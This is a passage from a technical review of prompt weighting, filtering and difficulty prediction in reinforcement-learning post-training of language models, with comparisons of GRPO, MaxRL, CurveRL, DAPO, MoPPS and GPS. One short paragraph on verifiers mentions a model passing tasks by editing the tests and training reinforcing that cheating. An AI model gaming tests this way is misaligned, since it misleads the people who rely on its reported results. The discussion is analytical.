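Sun and colleagues use these weights to define an effective prompt distribution. Take the probability of drawing each prompt, multiply it by the prompt's weight, and rescale so that the results add up to 1:

$$d(x) = \frac{D(x)\,w(x)}{Z}$$

On average, weighted updates on prompts drawn from D point in the same direction as unweighted updates on prompts drawn from d. A developer can therefore emphasize a prompt by either drawing it twice as often or doubling its weight.

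Any training method that weights prompts by pass rate therefore changes the effective mix of prompts, whether or not the developer intends it. The first section's mix had 90% arithmetic prompts (pass rate 95%) and 10% geometry prompts (pass rate 10%). GRPO's large-group weights are 4.6 for arithmetic and 3.3 for geometry, so geometry's effective share falls from 10% to 7.5%. With a weight of 1/p, where p is the pass rate, it would rise to 51%.

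Drawing a prompt more often and giving it a larger weight are equivalent only on average. Drawing it more often takes computing time but supplies new rollouts. A larger weight takes no extra computing time, but it amplifies the noise in the existing rollouts and has no effect on a group whose rewards are all equal. Decugis and colleagues estimate how many equally weighted prompts a weighted batch is worth with a formula from survey statistics, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With weights of 1/p in the arithmetic and geometry example, a batch of 256 prompts would be worth about 88 equally weighted ones.

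### Three objectives compared

REINFORCE, a 1992 method on which most later ones build, maximises the average pass rate, so its weight is 1. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation, does the same. Maximum-likelihood training maximises the average of log p, which gives a weight of 1/p. The right-hand columns show how strongly each objective changes the logistic model's parameter at five pass rates. Values are comparable only within a row, because changing the learning rate rescales the whole row.

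| Objective | Goal for each prompt | Weight | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, very large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Maximum likelihood, exact | log p | 1/p | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Maximum likelihood, 8 rollouts | approximates log p | $(1-(1-p)^7)/p$ | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

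The advantage of medium difficulty depends partly on the training objective. Exact maximum likelihood gives the strongest training signal on prompts that the model almost never solves. In practice, though, the model has to produce a correct answer before training can reinforce it, so the signal peaks at a pass rate of about 26% with eight rollouts per prompt and about 6% with 64.

The method in the last row comes from Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, who call it MaxRL. Compared with GRPO, it changes one line of code: the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, divided by that mean instead of by the standard deviation. They justify it with the series

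$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Log p can be expanded as −Σ (1−p)^k / k, where (1−p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Raising log p therefore lowers the chance of complete failure for every number of attempts. REINFORCE keeps only the k = 1 term, and each extra rollout in MaxRL adds another term.

Tajwar and colleagues compared MaxRL with GRPO by training Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths prompts. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. The larger difference was in pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. At large k, the GRPO models did worse than the untrained models, while the MaxRL models did better than both in seven of eight comparisons. But when a much smaller model was trained repeatedly on a fixed set of school maths problems, GRPO reached its best single-attempt accuracy after about 10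 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook it only after about 30.

GRPO gives a prompt the model solves 95% of the time the same weight as one it solves 5% of the time. Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that this is one reason why GRPO's pass@k falls when a dataset contains many easy prompts. Davis and Recht, writing before these experiments, saw no reason to prefer any of the transformed objectives to the plain pass rate, because all of them have the same optimum, a model that solves every prompt every time, and rank policies identically on a single prompt. That argument is sound for a model that can reach the optimum, but real runs stop long before then, and the weights influence which prompts the model has learned to solve.

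### Weights based on rank

Sun and colleagues object to fixed weights for another reason. Early in training most pass rates are close to 0, and late in training many are close to 1. A formula that looks only at p then gives similar weights to prompts that may differ a lot in how much the model could gain from them. Their method, CurveRL, compares each prompt with other prompts from recent steps:

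$$w(x) = \frac{f(p(x))}{F(p(x))}$$

F(p) is the share of recent prompts with a pass rate of p or lower, and f(p) is the density of prompts at p. A prompt gets a high weight if few others are harder and many are about equally hard. If pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, f(p) would be 1 and F(p) would be p, so the weight would be 1/p, as in maximum likelihood.

Suppose that 30% of recent mixed groups had one success in eight and 7% had seven. A new prompt with one success gets a weight of 0.30/0.30, or 1, and a new prompt with seven gets 0.07/1.00, or 0.07. If the two shares swap as the model improves, the weights become 0.07/0.07, still 1, and 0.30/1.00, or 0.30, so the easier prompt counts for more than before. GRPO's formula always gives the two prompts equal weights, and 1/p always gives the easier prompt a seventh of the harder one's weight.

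CurveRL's implementation is cruder than the theory. With eight rollouts per prompt, a group with both successes and failures can have only seven possible pass rates, so CurveRL uses seven weights, which it recalculates from the last ten steps. Prompts that the model failed all eight times still contribute nothing, even though some of them may be promising.

Sun and colleagues trained the same two Qwen3 models on about 53,000 maths prompts, with eight rollouts each. These are averages over five maths benchmarks:

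| Method | 1.7B, pass@1 | 1.7B, pass@64 | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.5% | 33.8% | 16.5% | 41.4% |
| GRPO | 16.1% | 32.6% | 25.1% | 43.7% |
| MaxRL | 16.9% | 37.7% | 26.4% | 48.7% |
| CurveRL | 17.1% | 39.9% | 26.7% | 53.4% |

On a single attempt, CurveRL beat MaxRL by only 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to matter. It raised pass@64 by 2.2 points for the 1.7B model and 4.7 points for the 4B model. The 1.7B model's gain is about as large as the difference that changing one setting can make. Calculating that model's weights from the last step alone, or from the last 50, lowered pass@64 by about 2 points on a slightly different set of five benchmarks. The 4B model's gain is more convincing, though it also comes only from maths.

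### Mixed rewards without a useful lesson

This mathematics describes only how one update affects the prompt that produced it. Bay and Yearick confirmed their formulas in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, but they gave each prompt its own parameter, so training on one could not affect another. In a language model, all prompts share the same weights. Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, analyse cases where an update that raises the pass rate on one prompt lowers it on another. Emphasising hard prompts can make this worse if their updates conflict with those of other prompts. Pass rates alone can't identify these conflicts, because the updates from two prompts at 50% may move the weights in the same direction or in opposite ones.

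Similarity between two prompts also doesn't guarantee that training on one will help with the other. In the theoretical model of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a preference for a strategy carries over to a new prompt to the extent that the two prompts share features, but the strategy may not work on the new prompt. For example, a habit of guessing a formula from small cases might carry over to problems where the pattern breaks down.

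*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes prompts that a model fails to learn to solve even though their groups contain both correct and incorrect rollouts. Measurements of the gradients showed little sign that the updates from correct and incorrect rollouts cancel out, either within a group or across the whole batch. Such cancellation would be a natural explanation if right and wrong answers shared their most important tokens.

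The pass rate also depends on the verifier. If a faulty verifier accepts half of all answers at random, the multiplier is at its maximum, but the accepted answers are on average no different from the rejected ones. The multiplier is just as large when the model passes a task half the time by editing the tests, and the updates then reinforce the cheating, as in the previous section's example.

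## How are prompts that teach nothing kept out of the batch?

Before training, developers can measure the model's pass rate on each prompt and delete those outside a chosen range. During training, they can drop any prompt whose sampled responses all receive the same reward, then either train on the remaining prompts or draw replacements until the batch is full. They can also permanently remove a prompt once the model has mastered it. Many systems combine these methods.

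### Filtering before training

Offline filtering needs no change to the training software:

1. Sample several rollouts for every prompt, from the starting model or another model.
2. Calculate the share of correct rollouts for each prompt.
3. Keep the prompts whose share lies within a band, such as 20% to 80%.
4. Train on the prompts that remain.

A few rollouts give only a rough estimate of a prompt's pass rate. If the true rate is 5%, eight rollouts all fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and the prompt looks unsolvable. If the true rate is 90%, all eight succeed 43% of the time, and the prompt looks fully solved. Sixteen rollouts reduce these error rates to 44% and 19% but take twice the compute.

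Suppose a collection has 1,000 prompts, all with a true pass rate of 5%. A filter that deletes every prompt the model fails in all eight attempts removes about 663 of them. The other 337 show an average pass rate of 15%, but only by luck. Their true rate is still 5%, so about two thirds of their groups will be all wrong in training too. The filter has deleted most of the prompts without making the rest more useful. If the model later reaches 30% on such problems, the deleted prompts would have been good training material. The filter works better on impossible prompts, because it removes all of them.

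Pass rates also change as the model learns. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, trained Qwen3-Base models on maths problems with eight rollouts per prompt. They measured groups on 5,000 prompts before training, and then during the first 200 training steps:

| Model size | Stage | All wrong | Mixed | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
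| 0.6B | Before training | 74% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6B | Average during training | 61% | 34% | 5% |
| 1.7B | Before training | 63% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 1.7B | Average during training | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| 4B | Before training | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 4B | Average during training | 30% | 49% | 21% |

The 4B model's share of mixed groups barely changed, but the unmixed groups shifted from all wrong toward all correct. An offline filter would have found no prompts that were too easy, yet a fifth of the groups were soon all correct. It would also have deleted half the prompts as unsolvable, though the model could later solve many of them at least some of the time.

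A developer can measure prompt difficulty again between stages, as Washbourne and colleagues did for ZAYA1-8B. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the estimates still go out of date between measurements, because the policy changes at every step. Measuring also takes a lot of compute. Yoo and colleagues had 40,306 training prompts, so sampling eight rollouts per prompt would produce about 322,000 rollouts, roughly as many as they used in 157 training steps.

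### Dropping groups with equal rewards

The simplest check during training uses rollouts the model has already generated. The software draws a batch as usual, scores every group, discards any group whose rewards are all identical, and updates the model on the rest. Because the check and the update use the same rollouts, every remaining group is certain to have mixed rewards.

Yoo and colleagues discarded such groups without replacing them. Of the 2,048 rollouts in each step, an average of 692 remained for the 0.6B model and 999 for the 4B model. Discarding them saves little time because the model has already written all the answers. After the discards, updating the weights took only 9% to 21% of each step in their ordinary GRPO runs.

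The number of remaining groups can also fall very low. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes two runs that generated four answers to each of 288 prompts at every step. At the last logged step, only 108 groups remained in one run and 60 in the other. If the software still divides the total update by 288, the update shrinks. If it divides by the number of remaining groups, the update keeps its size but becomes noisier, because luck in individual rollouts has more effect on an average over fewer groups.

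Developers must also decide which rewards the filter compares. Many systems add bonuses for format or length, so a group of eight wrong answers can still have different rewards. If the filter keeps the group because of those differences, the update teaches only format or length. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), which trains models on visual Sudoku puzzles, therefore checks only whether the answers are correct.

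The choice of filter matters more when the reward has several components. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a data-analysis agent on a reward that combined the share of code steps that ran, a verifier's ratings of the agent's inferences and a judge's score for the result. Two rollouts will rarely have exactly the same total reward, so a filter that removes prompts whose rollouts all have equal totals would remove almost none.

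### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced a version that keeps the batch size constant:

1. Draw prompts and sample a group of rollouts for each.
2. Discard groups that are all correct or all wrong.
3. Add the remaining groups to a buffer.
4. If the buffer is not yet full, return to step 1. Otherwise, update the model.

The ByteDance team noticed that the share of prompts whose sampled answers were all correct kept rising during training, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch.

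If a share q of groups is mixed, filling a batch of B prompts takes B/q prompts on average. The shares that Yoo and colleagues measured give these costs for a batch of 256, with eight rollouts per prompt:

| Model size | Mixed groups | Prompts needed | Rollouts needed | Compared with no refilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 34% | 753 | 6,024 | 2.9 times |
| 1.7B | 44% | 582 | 4,655 | 2.3 times |
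| 4B | 49% | 522 | 4,180 | 2.0 times |

These are estimates, because refilling would change how quickly the models learn and therefore how many groups are mixed. Refilling becomes impractical when the model almost never succeeds. On the hardest puzzles in *AdaC-GRPO*, 99.7% of DAPO's groups contained only wrong answers, and larger groups did not solve the problem. At that rate, filling a batch of 256 would take about 85,000 prompts. Prompts this hard need some other source of successful answers.

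*Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tries to avoid most of the extra computation by predicting which prompts will give mixed groups before the model answers them. Yoo and colleagues instead reuse recent rollouts with large advantages. Their 4B model's average on five maths benchmarks rose from 27.8% to 29.4%, but the standard deviations across three runs of each method were 1.0 and 2.3 points. They did not compare their method with dynamic sampling.

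### What refilling changes

Dynamic sampling does not change the average direction of the update. Let g be the update from one group, ignoring clipping and the KL penalty. Unmixed groups have g = 0, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\,g \mid \text{mixed}\,] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,g\,]}{P(\text{mixed})}$$

When 34% of groups are mixed, filtering makes the average update about three times as long but doesn't change its direction. Ordinary GRPO on 753 prompts would produce the same total but divide it by 753 instead of 256. The AdamW optimiser, which DAPO used, largely cancels this difference in scale, so the main benefits are probably a less noisy update and a batch that doesn't shrink as the model improves.

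Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that dynamic sampling has a harmful side effect. They prove that, at a pass rate of 10% with eight rollouts, dynamic sampling multiplies the average advantage of a wrong answer by 1.92 and leaves that of a correct answer almost unchanged. They conclude that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen instead of making full use of its rare correct ones.

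The calculation is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. At this pass rate, 48% of wrong answers come from all-wrong groups and have zero advantage. Removing them raises the average size of the advantage among the remaining wrong answers, but it doesn't change any advantage in a mixed group. The positive and negative advantages in each group still cancel exactly.

Gan and colleagues' remedy of giving rare successes more weight may be useful whether or not filtering had caused a problem. They doubled the advantage of correct answers on prompts with a measured pass rate below 50%, and average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks was about 5% higher than with the best of the three other methods they tested.

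### DAPO's evidence

The ByteDance team trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 maths problems, with 512 prompts per batch and 16 rollouts each. They added their changes to GRPO one at a time and tested each version on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, averaging 32 attempts:

| Changes so far | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Allow unlikely tokens to gain probability faster | 38% |
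| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42% |
| Dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest single gain, 8 points. But the team added it last, so the table doesn't show how much it would help without the other changes. Each step also used more rollouts, so part of the gain may come from an effectively larger batch.

The team reports that training time still fell, because the model needed fewer steps. In their system, all the machines wait for the longest answers to finish, so idle machines can process extra prompts in the meantime. A system with no idle machines would save less time.

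*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling added over 25% to the time per step without reliably improving results. However, its explanation describes removing correct answers from within a group, whereas DAPO removes whole groups, so the paper may have tested a different method.

### Keeping only medium difficulty

A group with one success in eight is mixed, but it usually produces a smaller update than an evenly split group. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether to discard such groups too. Their software works on many prompts at once, drawing the least-visited ones first, and keeps each finished group whose pass rate is within a given range. When the batch is full, it cancels the unfinished work.

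They first trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate about 1,100 worked solutions, then ran 256 steps of GRPO with 16 prompts per batch and 16 rollouts each. The scores are averages over MATH500, AIME, AMC, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench:

| Groups kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3% |
| Mixed groups only | 27.3% |
| Pass rate 10–90% | 28.4% |
| Pass rate 20–80% | 29.8% |
| Pass rate 30–70% | 30.1% |
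| Pass rate 40–60% | 29.9% |

A single AIME problem changes this average by about 0.7 points, so the one-point gain from keeping only mixed groups means little. The 3.8-point gain from the 30–70% band is more convincing, especially because the neighbouring bands did almost as well. With Qwen2.5-7B, that band raised the average from 39.6% to 41.8%, while keeping all mixed groups raised it to only 39.9%.

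Unlike dynamic sampling, a narrow band discards groups that would have contributed to the update, so it shifts the distribution of prompts the model trains on towards medium difficulty.

The filtered 3B runs passed plain GRPO's best validation score sooner, both in steps and in hours. The 40–60% band did so in under half the steps, but its total training time was longer because it rejected so many groups. It accepts only groups with seven, eight or nine successes in 16 rollouts. Even a prompt with a true pass rate of exactly 50% is accepted just 55% of the time, compared with 92% for the 30–70% band.

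Bae and colleagues also compared online and offline filtering, using a 20–80% band for both. Offline filtering by the starting model's pass rates gave no gain over plain GRPO (26.3%). Filtering by the pass rates of a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave 28.4%, still below the online filter's 29.8%. The stronger model's pass rates on the training problems were higher than the starting model's but lower than the fully trained model's, so they may have better matched the model's ability partway through training.

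Models trained with filters that removed only hard prompts or only easy ones scored between 23.8% and 25.9%, below plain GRPO. Bae and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Their format and language bonuses could also have contributed, because a filter that removes only easy prompts fills more of the batch with all-wrong groups, in which only these bonuses can differ between answers.

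These runs are too short to show whether filtering raises the level a model eventually reaches. ScaleRL, a much larger study, examines that question.

### Retiring mastered prompts

Dynamic sampling still generates rollouts for mastered prompts whenever it draws them. *ReNCE* (Zhang and Stratos, 2026) avoids this by permanently removing a prompt once more than 80% of its rollouts succeed, which means at least seven of eight in their setup.

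Because retirement is permanent, one high score by chance can remove a prompt that the model still often fails. A prompt with a true pass rate of 75% reaches seven successes 37% of the time. If its pass rate doesn't change, it has about a 75% chance of being retired within three visits. The rule also doesn't bring back a retired problem if the model later forgets how to solve it. A developer could require high scores on several visits, or occasionally test retired prompts again. Zhang and Stratos report no comparison with and without retirement, so their results don't show how much it saves or loses.

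As printed, the paper's algorithm counts a rollout as a success if it shares the group's highest reward. If eight wrong answers all earned the same small formatting reward, they would count as eight successes, and the rule would retire a prompt that the model has never solved. A working system needs to use the share of correct answers instead, which is how the paper's text describes the figure.

Zhang and Stratos also temporarily skip any prompt with a pass rate above 50%. Their training method, ReNCE, doesn't use advantages. It separates each group into its best answers and the rest, and raises the probability of each best answer relative to the rest. They trained Qwen3-4B with ReNCE and DAPO, and averaged six maths benchmarks:

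| Method | All mixed groups | Pass rate of 50% or lower |
|---|---|---|
| ReNCE | 58.9% | 63.0% |
| DAPO | 61.8% | 61.5% |

With the easier prompts included, ReNCE improved at first and then became unstable. Zhang and Stratos suggest that groups with few wrong answers offer too little contrast for ReNCE's objective. About two thirds of ReNCE's gain came from two AIME tests with 30 problems each, so the size of the gain is uncertain. For DAPO, the difference of 0.3 points gives no reason to discard the easier half of the mixed groups, particularly since replacing them takes more rollouts.

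## Can a prompt's difficulty be predicted before answers are generated?

Dynamic sampling can identify a useless prompt only after the model has answered it eight or sixteen times. This would roughly double the number of rollouts for a 4B model, according to figures from Yoo and colleagues. A method that estimated pass rates in advance could avoid most of the extra rollouts, because the model would answer only the prompts predicted to be useful.

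The difficulty estimate can be rough. Most methods aim for a pass rate of 50%, where rewards vary most, but with eight rollouts, any prompt with a pass rate between 25% and 75% produces both right and wrong answers at least about 90% of the time. Wrongly skipping a good prompt is harder to correct than wrongly picking a bad one, because a skipped prompt gets no new rollouts, while a picked prompt wastes only one group of rollouts and the result corrects the estimate.

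### A running estimate for each prompt

*Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoPPS, which estimates each prompt's pass rate with a separate Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1. Its two parameters, α and β, work like counts of successes and failures, and its mean is α/(α+β). Every prompt starts at Beta(1,1), which treats all pass rates as equally likely.

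Suppose the model solves a new prompt in 2 of 8 rollouts. MoPPS adds 2 to α and 6 to β, which gives Beta(3,7), with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. The observed rate was 0.25, but the flat starting belief pulls the estimate slightly towards 0.5. Each training step then goes like this:

1. Pick a random set of candidate prompts, larger than the batch.
2. Draw one random value from each candidate's Beta distribution.
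3. Train on the prompts whose values are closest to the target, normally 0.5.
4. Update the beliefs about those prompts with their new results.

Drawing a random value instead of using the mean (a technique called Thompson sampling) gives prompts with uncertain pass rates a chance of selection.

Old results become less relevant as the model changes. MoPPS therefore shrinks the old counts towards their starting values, α₀ and β₀, before it adds s new successes from k rollouts:

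$$\alpha' = \lambda\alpha + (1-\lambda)\alpha_0 + s, \qquad \beta' = \lambda\beta + (1-\lambda)\beta_0 + k - s$$

If the model gets 6 of 8 answers right the next time it sees the prompt at Beta(3,7), λ = 1 keeps all the old evidence and gives Beta(9,9), with a mean of 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the update gives Beta(8,6), with a mean of 0.57. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, λ = 0.5 worked better than keeping all the evidence or only the latest group of answers. The maths runs used no discounting.

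The rank correlation between predicted and measured pass rates was above 0.5 on all the tasks (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Qu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error, but it is too loose to be useful with eight rollouts. At λ = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the bound settles at about 1.5, which is more than the largest possible error in an estimated pass rate, 1.

The training results are much better evidence. Uniform sampling and MoPPS used the same number of rollouts:

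| Task and model size | Uniform | Dynamic sampling | MoPPS | Rollouts, uniform and MoPPS | Rollouts, dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 1.5B | 48.6% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 737,000 | 2,933,000 |
| Maths, 7B | 59.3% | 62.4% | 62.2% | 287,000 | 1,147,000 |
| Countdown, 3B | 54.6% | 61.3% | 60.7% | 246,000 | 1,141,000 |
| Countdown, 7B | 65.6% | 71.0% | 70.7% | 246,000 | 1,006,000 |
| Geometry with diagrams, 3B | 40.7% | 44.3% | 45.2% | 492,000 | 1,262,000 |
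| Geometry with diagrams, 7B | 46.2% | 48.1% | 48.2% | 328,000 | 782,000 |

In every comparison, MoPPS came within a point of dynamic sampling while using 22% to 42% as many rollouts. Its lead over uniform sampling on maths may be somewhat inflated, because performance collapsed during the uniform sampling runs.

Qu and colleagues also tried targets of 0.3 and 0.7 on Countdown with the 3B model, and both gave worse results than 0.5. The higher target filled batches with prompts that the model always solved, and the lower one brought in too many that it never solved. These results don't show that prompts with a true pass rate of 50% are the most useful for training. A prompt with a true rate of 30% gives a mixed group 94% of the time, so the unsolved prompts must have entered the batch through prediction errors. After eight failures in a row, the belief about a prompt's pass rate is Beta(1,9),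 and a draw near 0.3 is about 15 times as likely as a draw near 0.5. When estimates are this uncertain, 0.5 is the safest target because it is farthest from both extremes.

With the same belief, MoPPS will also rarely retry the prompt, even though the model may soon learn to solve it. A sample from Beta(1,9) falls between 0.4 and 0.6 only 1% of the time, compared with 20% for an untried prompt. Discounting doesn't help, because MoPPS applies it only when it visits a prompt. A developer could let every belief flatten gradually the longer its prompt goes unvisited.

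Estimates that are never updated do even worse. Qu and colleagues tested a variant that measured every prompt with eight rollouts from the starting model and then kept those estimates fixed. It did reasonably well early in training but worse later, as its predictions drifted from the measured pass rates. *Learning Like Humans* (2025) calls this drift "Difficulty Shift" and found that it grew as the model moved away from its starting point. To correct for it, the paper re-ranks only the next batch of prompts with the current model, which takes much less computation than measuring the whole collection again.

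### A predictor shared by all prompts

Keeping a separate difficulty estimate for each prompt requires training on the same prompts repeatedly. The maths run with the 1.5B model made about 12 passes through 7,500 problems, so most prompts could build up a history of results. In a run that makes only one pass through a large collection, most prompts have no history when they come up.

*Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains a value model to predict the pass rate of any prompt. The method, PCL, trains this model alongside the policy and selects prompts with predicted pass rates near 50%. On the MATH dataset, PCL identified medium-difficulty prompts 12.1 times as fast as filtering by rollouts, and on DeepScaleR, a larger set of competition problems, it was 16.9 times as fast. The whole training run speeds up by much less, because the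 policy must still answer the selected prompts and be updated.

DEPO, the method in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, also uses a difficulty estimator to filter prompts before the model answers them. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) estimates difficulty from the partition function, which some training methods already learn. This is the constant that makes a set of probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose a method multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 10 and leaves wrong answers alone. The partition function is the new total, 1 + 9p, where p is the pass rate, so p can be calculated from it.

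MoPPS's developers later built a shared predictor called GPS, described in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). GPS is a network with 20 million parameters, under 1% of the size of most language models. Its first input is an embedding of the prompt, a list of numbers that roughly represents the text's meaning. The second summarises the latest batch, including which prompts the model tried and how often it solved them. The network uses both inputs to predict a pass rate for every prompt in the collection, including those the model hasn't tried, and it trains on the measured rates after each step.

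Embeddings alone predict difficulty poorly. When Qu and colleagues estimated a prompt's difficulty from the pass rates of similar prompts, the correlation with its measured difficulty was only about 0.2. Removing the summary of recent results also lowered the trained model's scores. The paper proves that an ideal predictor with the full training history is at least as accurate as one with only a single prompt's history. This doesn't guarantee that a small trained network will do better, but in practice GPS's predictions had a higher rank correlation with measured pass rates than MoPPS's.

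Qu and colleagues compared six ways of choosing prompts, in runs of roughly one pass through 40,315 DeepScaleR problems or 20,000 Countdown puzzles. GRESO, one of the six, uses each prompt's past rewards to decide how likely it is to skip the prompt. The table gives average scores, with total training time in brackets:

| Method | Maths, 1.5B | Maths, 7B | Countdown, 4B | Countdown, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
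| Uniform | 54.9% (16 h) | 65.5% (40 h) | 62.5% (2.9 h) | 62.9% (4.3 h) |
| PCL | 55.8% (17 h) | 66.5% (50 h) | 61.9% (3.2 h) | 64.2% (5.1 h) |
| GRESO | 55.2% (27 h) | 65.8% (53 h) | 63.8% (4.9 h) | 64.6% (6.2 h) |
| MoPPS | 55.4% (17 h) | 65.9% (42 h) | 63.4% (2.8 h) | 65.7% (4.3 h) |
| Dynamic sampling | 56.5% (30 h) | 67.0% (77 h) | 66.2% (4.9 h) | 68.5% (6.9 h) |
| GPS | 56.5% (16 h) | 67.4% (49 h) | 66.6% (3.4 h) | 68.6% (5.0 h) |

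MoPPS improved on uniform sampling by only a quarter to a half as much as dynamic sampling did. In its developers' earlier experiments, its improvement had been nearly as large as dynamic sampling's. The number of passes probably explains most of the difference between these results. GPS matched dynamic sampling in 28% to 47% less time.

GPS reached the same performance as uniform sampling in 1.4 to 2 times fewer steps, but three of its four complete runs took longer than the uniform ones. Selecting prompts and updating the predictor took under two seconds per step. The extra time came from the model's answers, which were longer on medium-difficulty prompts.

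Prediction also works with training methods that generate only one answer per prompt, whereas dynamic sampling needs several answers to the same prompt. In PPO training with one answer per prompt, MoPPS raised accuracy on Countdown from 62.3% to 69.1%.

### Feedback loops and repetitive batches

A predictor learns only from the prompts it selects. If it starts selecting mostly one kind of geometry problem, it will get little new data about other prompts, and its estimates for them will get worse. Qu and colleagues warn that this feedback loop can narrow the training set for both the predictor and the language model. Even with accurate predictions, the prompts with predicted success rates closest to 50% may be near-copies of each other, so that a batch of 256 contains far fewer than 256 substantially different problems.

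Their remedy is to score whole batches, with a bonus for variety:

$$U = -\sum_{x}\,(\hat{p}(x) - 0.5)^2 + \mu D$$

Here $\hat{p}(x)$ is the predicted pass rate and μ sets the size of the bonus. D is the sum of the embedding distances between all pairs of prompts in the batch, plus their distances from the prompts in the previous batch. Finding the best batch would take too long, so the software adds one prompt at a time, always choosing the one that raises the score most.

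Removing D clearly lowered performance on both maths and Countdown. On Countdown, removing only the distances from the previous batch lowered it less. D also increased the share of groups with mixed rewards. This supports the feedback-loop explanation, because without a feedback loop, a bonus that trades difficulty for variety would be expected to lower that share. However, too large a bonus hurt performance.

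Adding up the distances between prompts does not reliably prevent near-copies. If four prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, spacing them evenly gives a total pairwise distance of 3.33, but placing two at each end gives 4, even though the two at each end are then almost identical. This is probably less of a problem with embeddings, which have many dimensions, but penalizing prompts for being too close to their nearest neighbour would address repetition more directly.

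### Screening with a few rollouts

A developer can also take a small sample of answers before generating a full group. In SPEED-RL, Zhang and colleagues first generate four to eight answers per prompt and drop the prompt if all the answers are correct or all are wrong. Otherwise they generate the rest, for a total of 24, and train the model on all of them.

Suppose half the prompts in a collection are impossible and the model solves each of the others 50% of the time. With full groups of 24, both uniform and dynamic sampling use 48 rollouts for every mixed group. If each prompt is first screened with four rollouts, about 44% pass. Finding one that passes takes about 9 rollouts and completing its group takes 20 more, for a total of 29.

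SPEED-RL keeps the machines busy by screening the next batch while it completes the current one, so some screening rollouts come from a slightly older version of the policy.

Zhang and colleagues measured the hours that Qwen2.5-Math models needed to reach fixed accuracy targets. When the 7B model trained on DeepScaleR, screening cut the time to reach 80% on MATH500 from 11.1 hours to 2.9 compared with uniform sampling, and from 16.2 to 5.7 compared with dynamic sampling. The speed-up averaged 3.3 times across all comparisons and ranged from 1.1 to 6.1. These figures are provisional because of the unexplained issue with the preprint. They are also weak evidence about final scores, because timing stopped when a model reached the chosen target.

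Screening shifts training towards prompts of medium difficulty, as a narrow difficulty band does. A prompt with a pass rate of 5% passes a four-rollout screen only 19% of the time, though a full group of 24 rollouts would contain both right and wrong answers 71% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that solves every prompt every time still maximizes this changed objective. In their tests, screens of six or eight rollouts let through more very easy and very hard prompts and slowed learning.

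Judging difficulty from a small sample also produces more errors, because the answers are more likely to all get the same reward by chance. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) retries search queries after a group with equal rewards. With groups of four instead of eight, about 17% more of the queries that had looked too hard later produced groups with mixed rewards, as did 23% more of those that had looked too easy.

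*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) therefore handles prompts that fail screening according to how many of their first rollouts succeed. It postpones a prompt to a later attempt if fewer than 12.5% succeed, skips it for the current round if more than 75% do, and permanently removes it only if all of them do. With eight screening rollouts, it would postpone a prompt with no successes and skip one with seven.

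### Learning the selection rule

All these methods assume that prompts the model answers correctly about half the time are worth practising on. *Actor-Curator* (2026) instead learns which prompts improve the policy. It treats selection as a bandit problem in which each prompt is an option and the reward is the policy's improvement after training. In tests with Qwen2.5-3B, it reached higher peak scores within 100 steps than PCL and SEC, which chooses between predefined categories of problem. It also matched or beat uniform sampling in fewer steps. Other methods, such as *DUMP*, schedule training across whole datasets.

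Choosing prompts by how much they improve the model is more direct than choosing prompts of medium difficulty, but improvement is harder to measure. One update usually combines many prompts and changes the model only slightly, so it is hard to tell which prompts helped.

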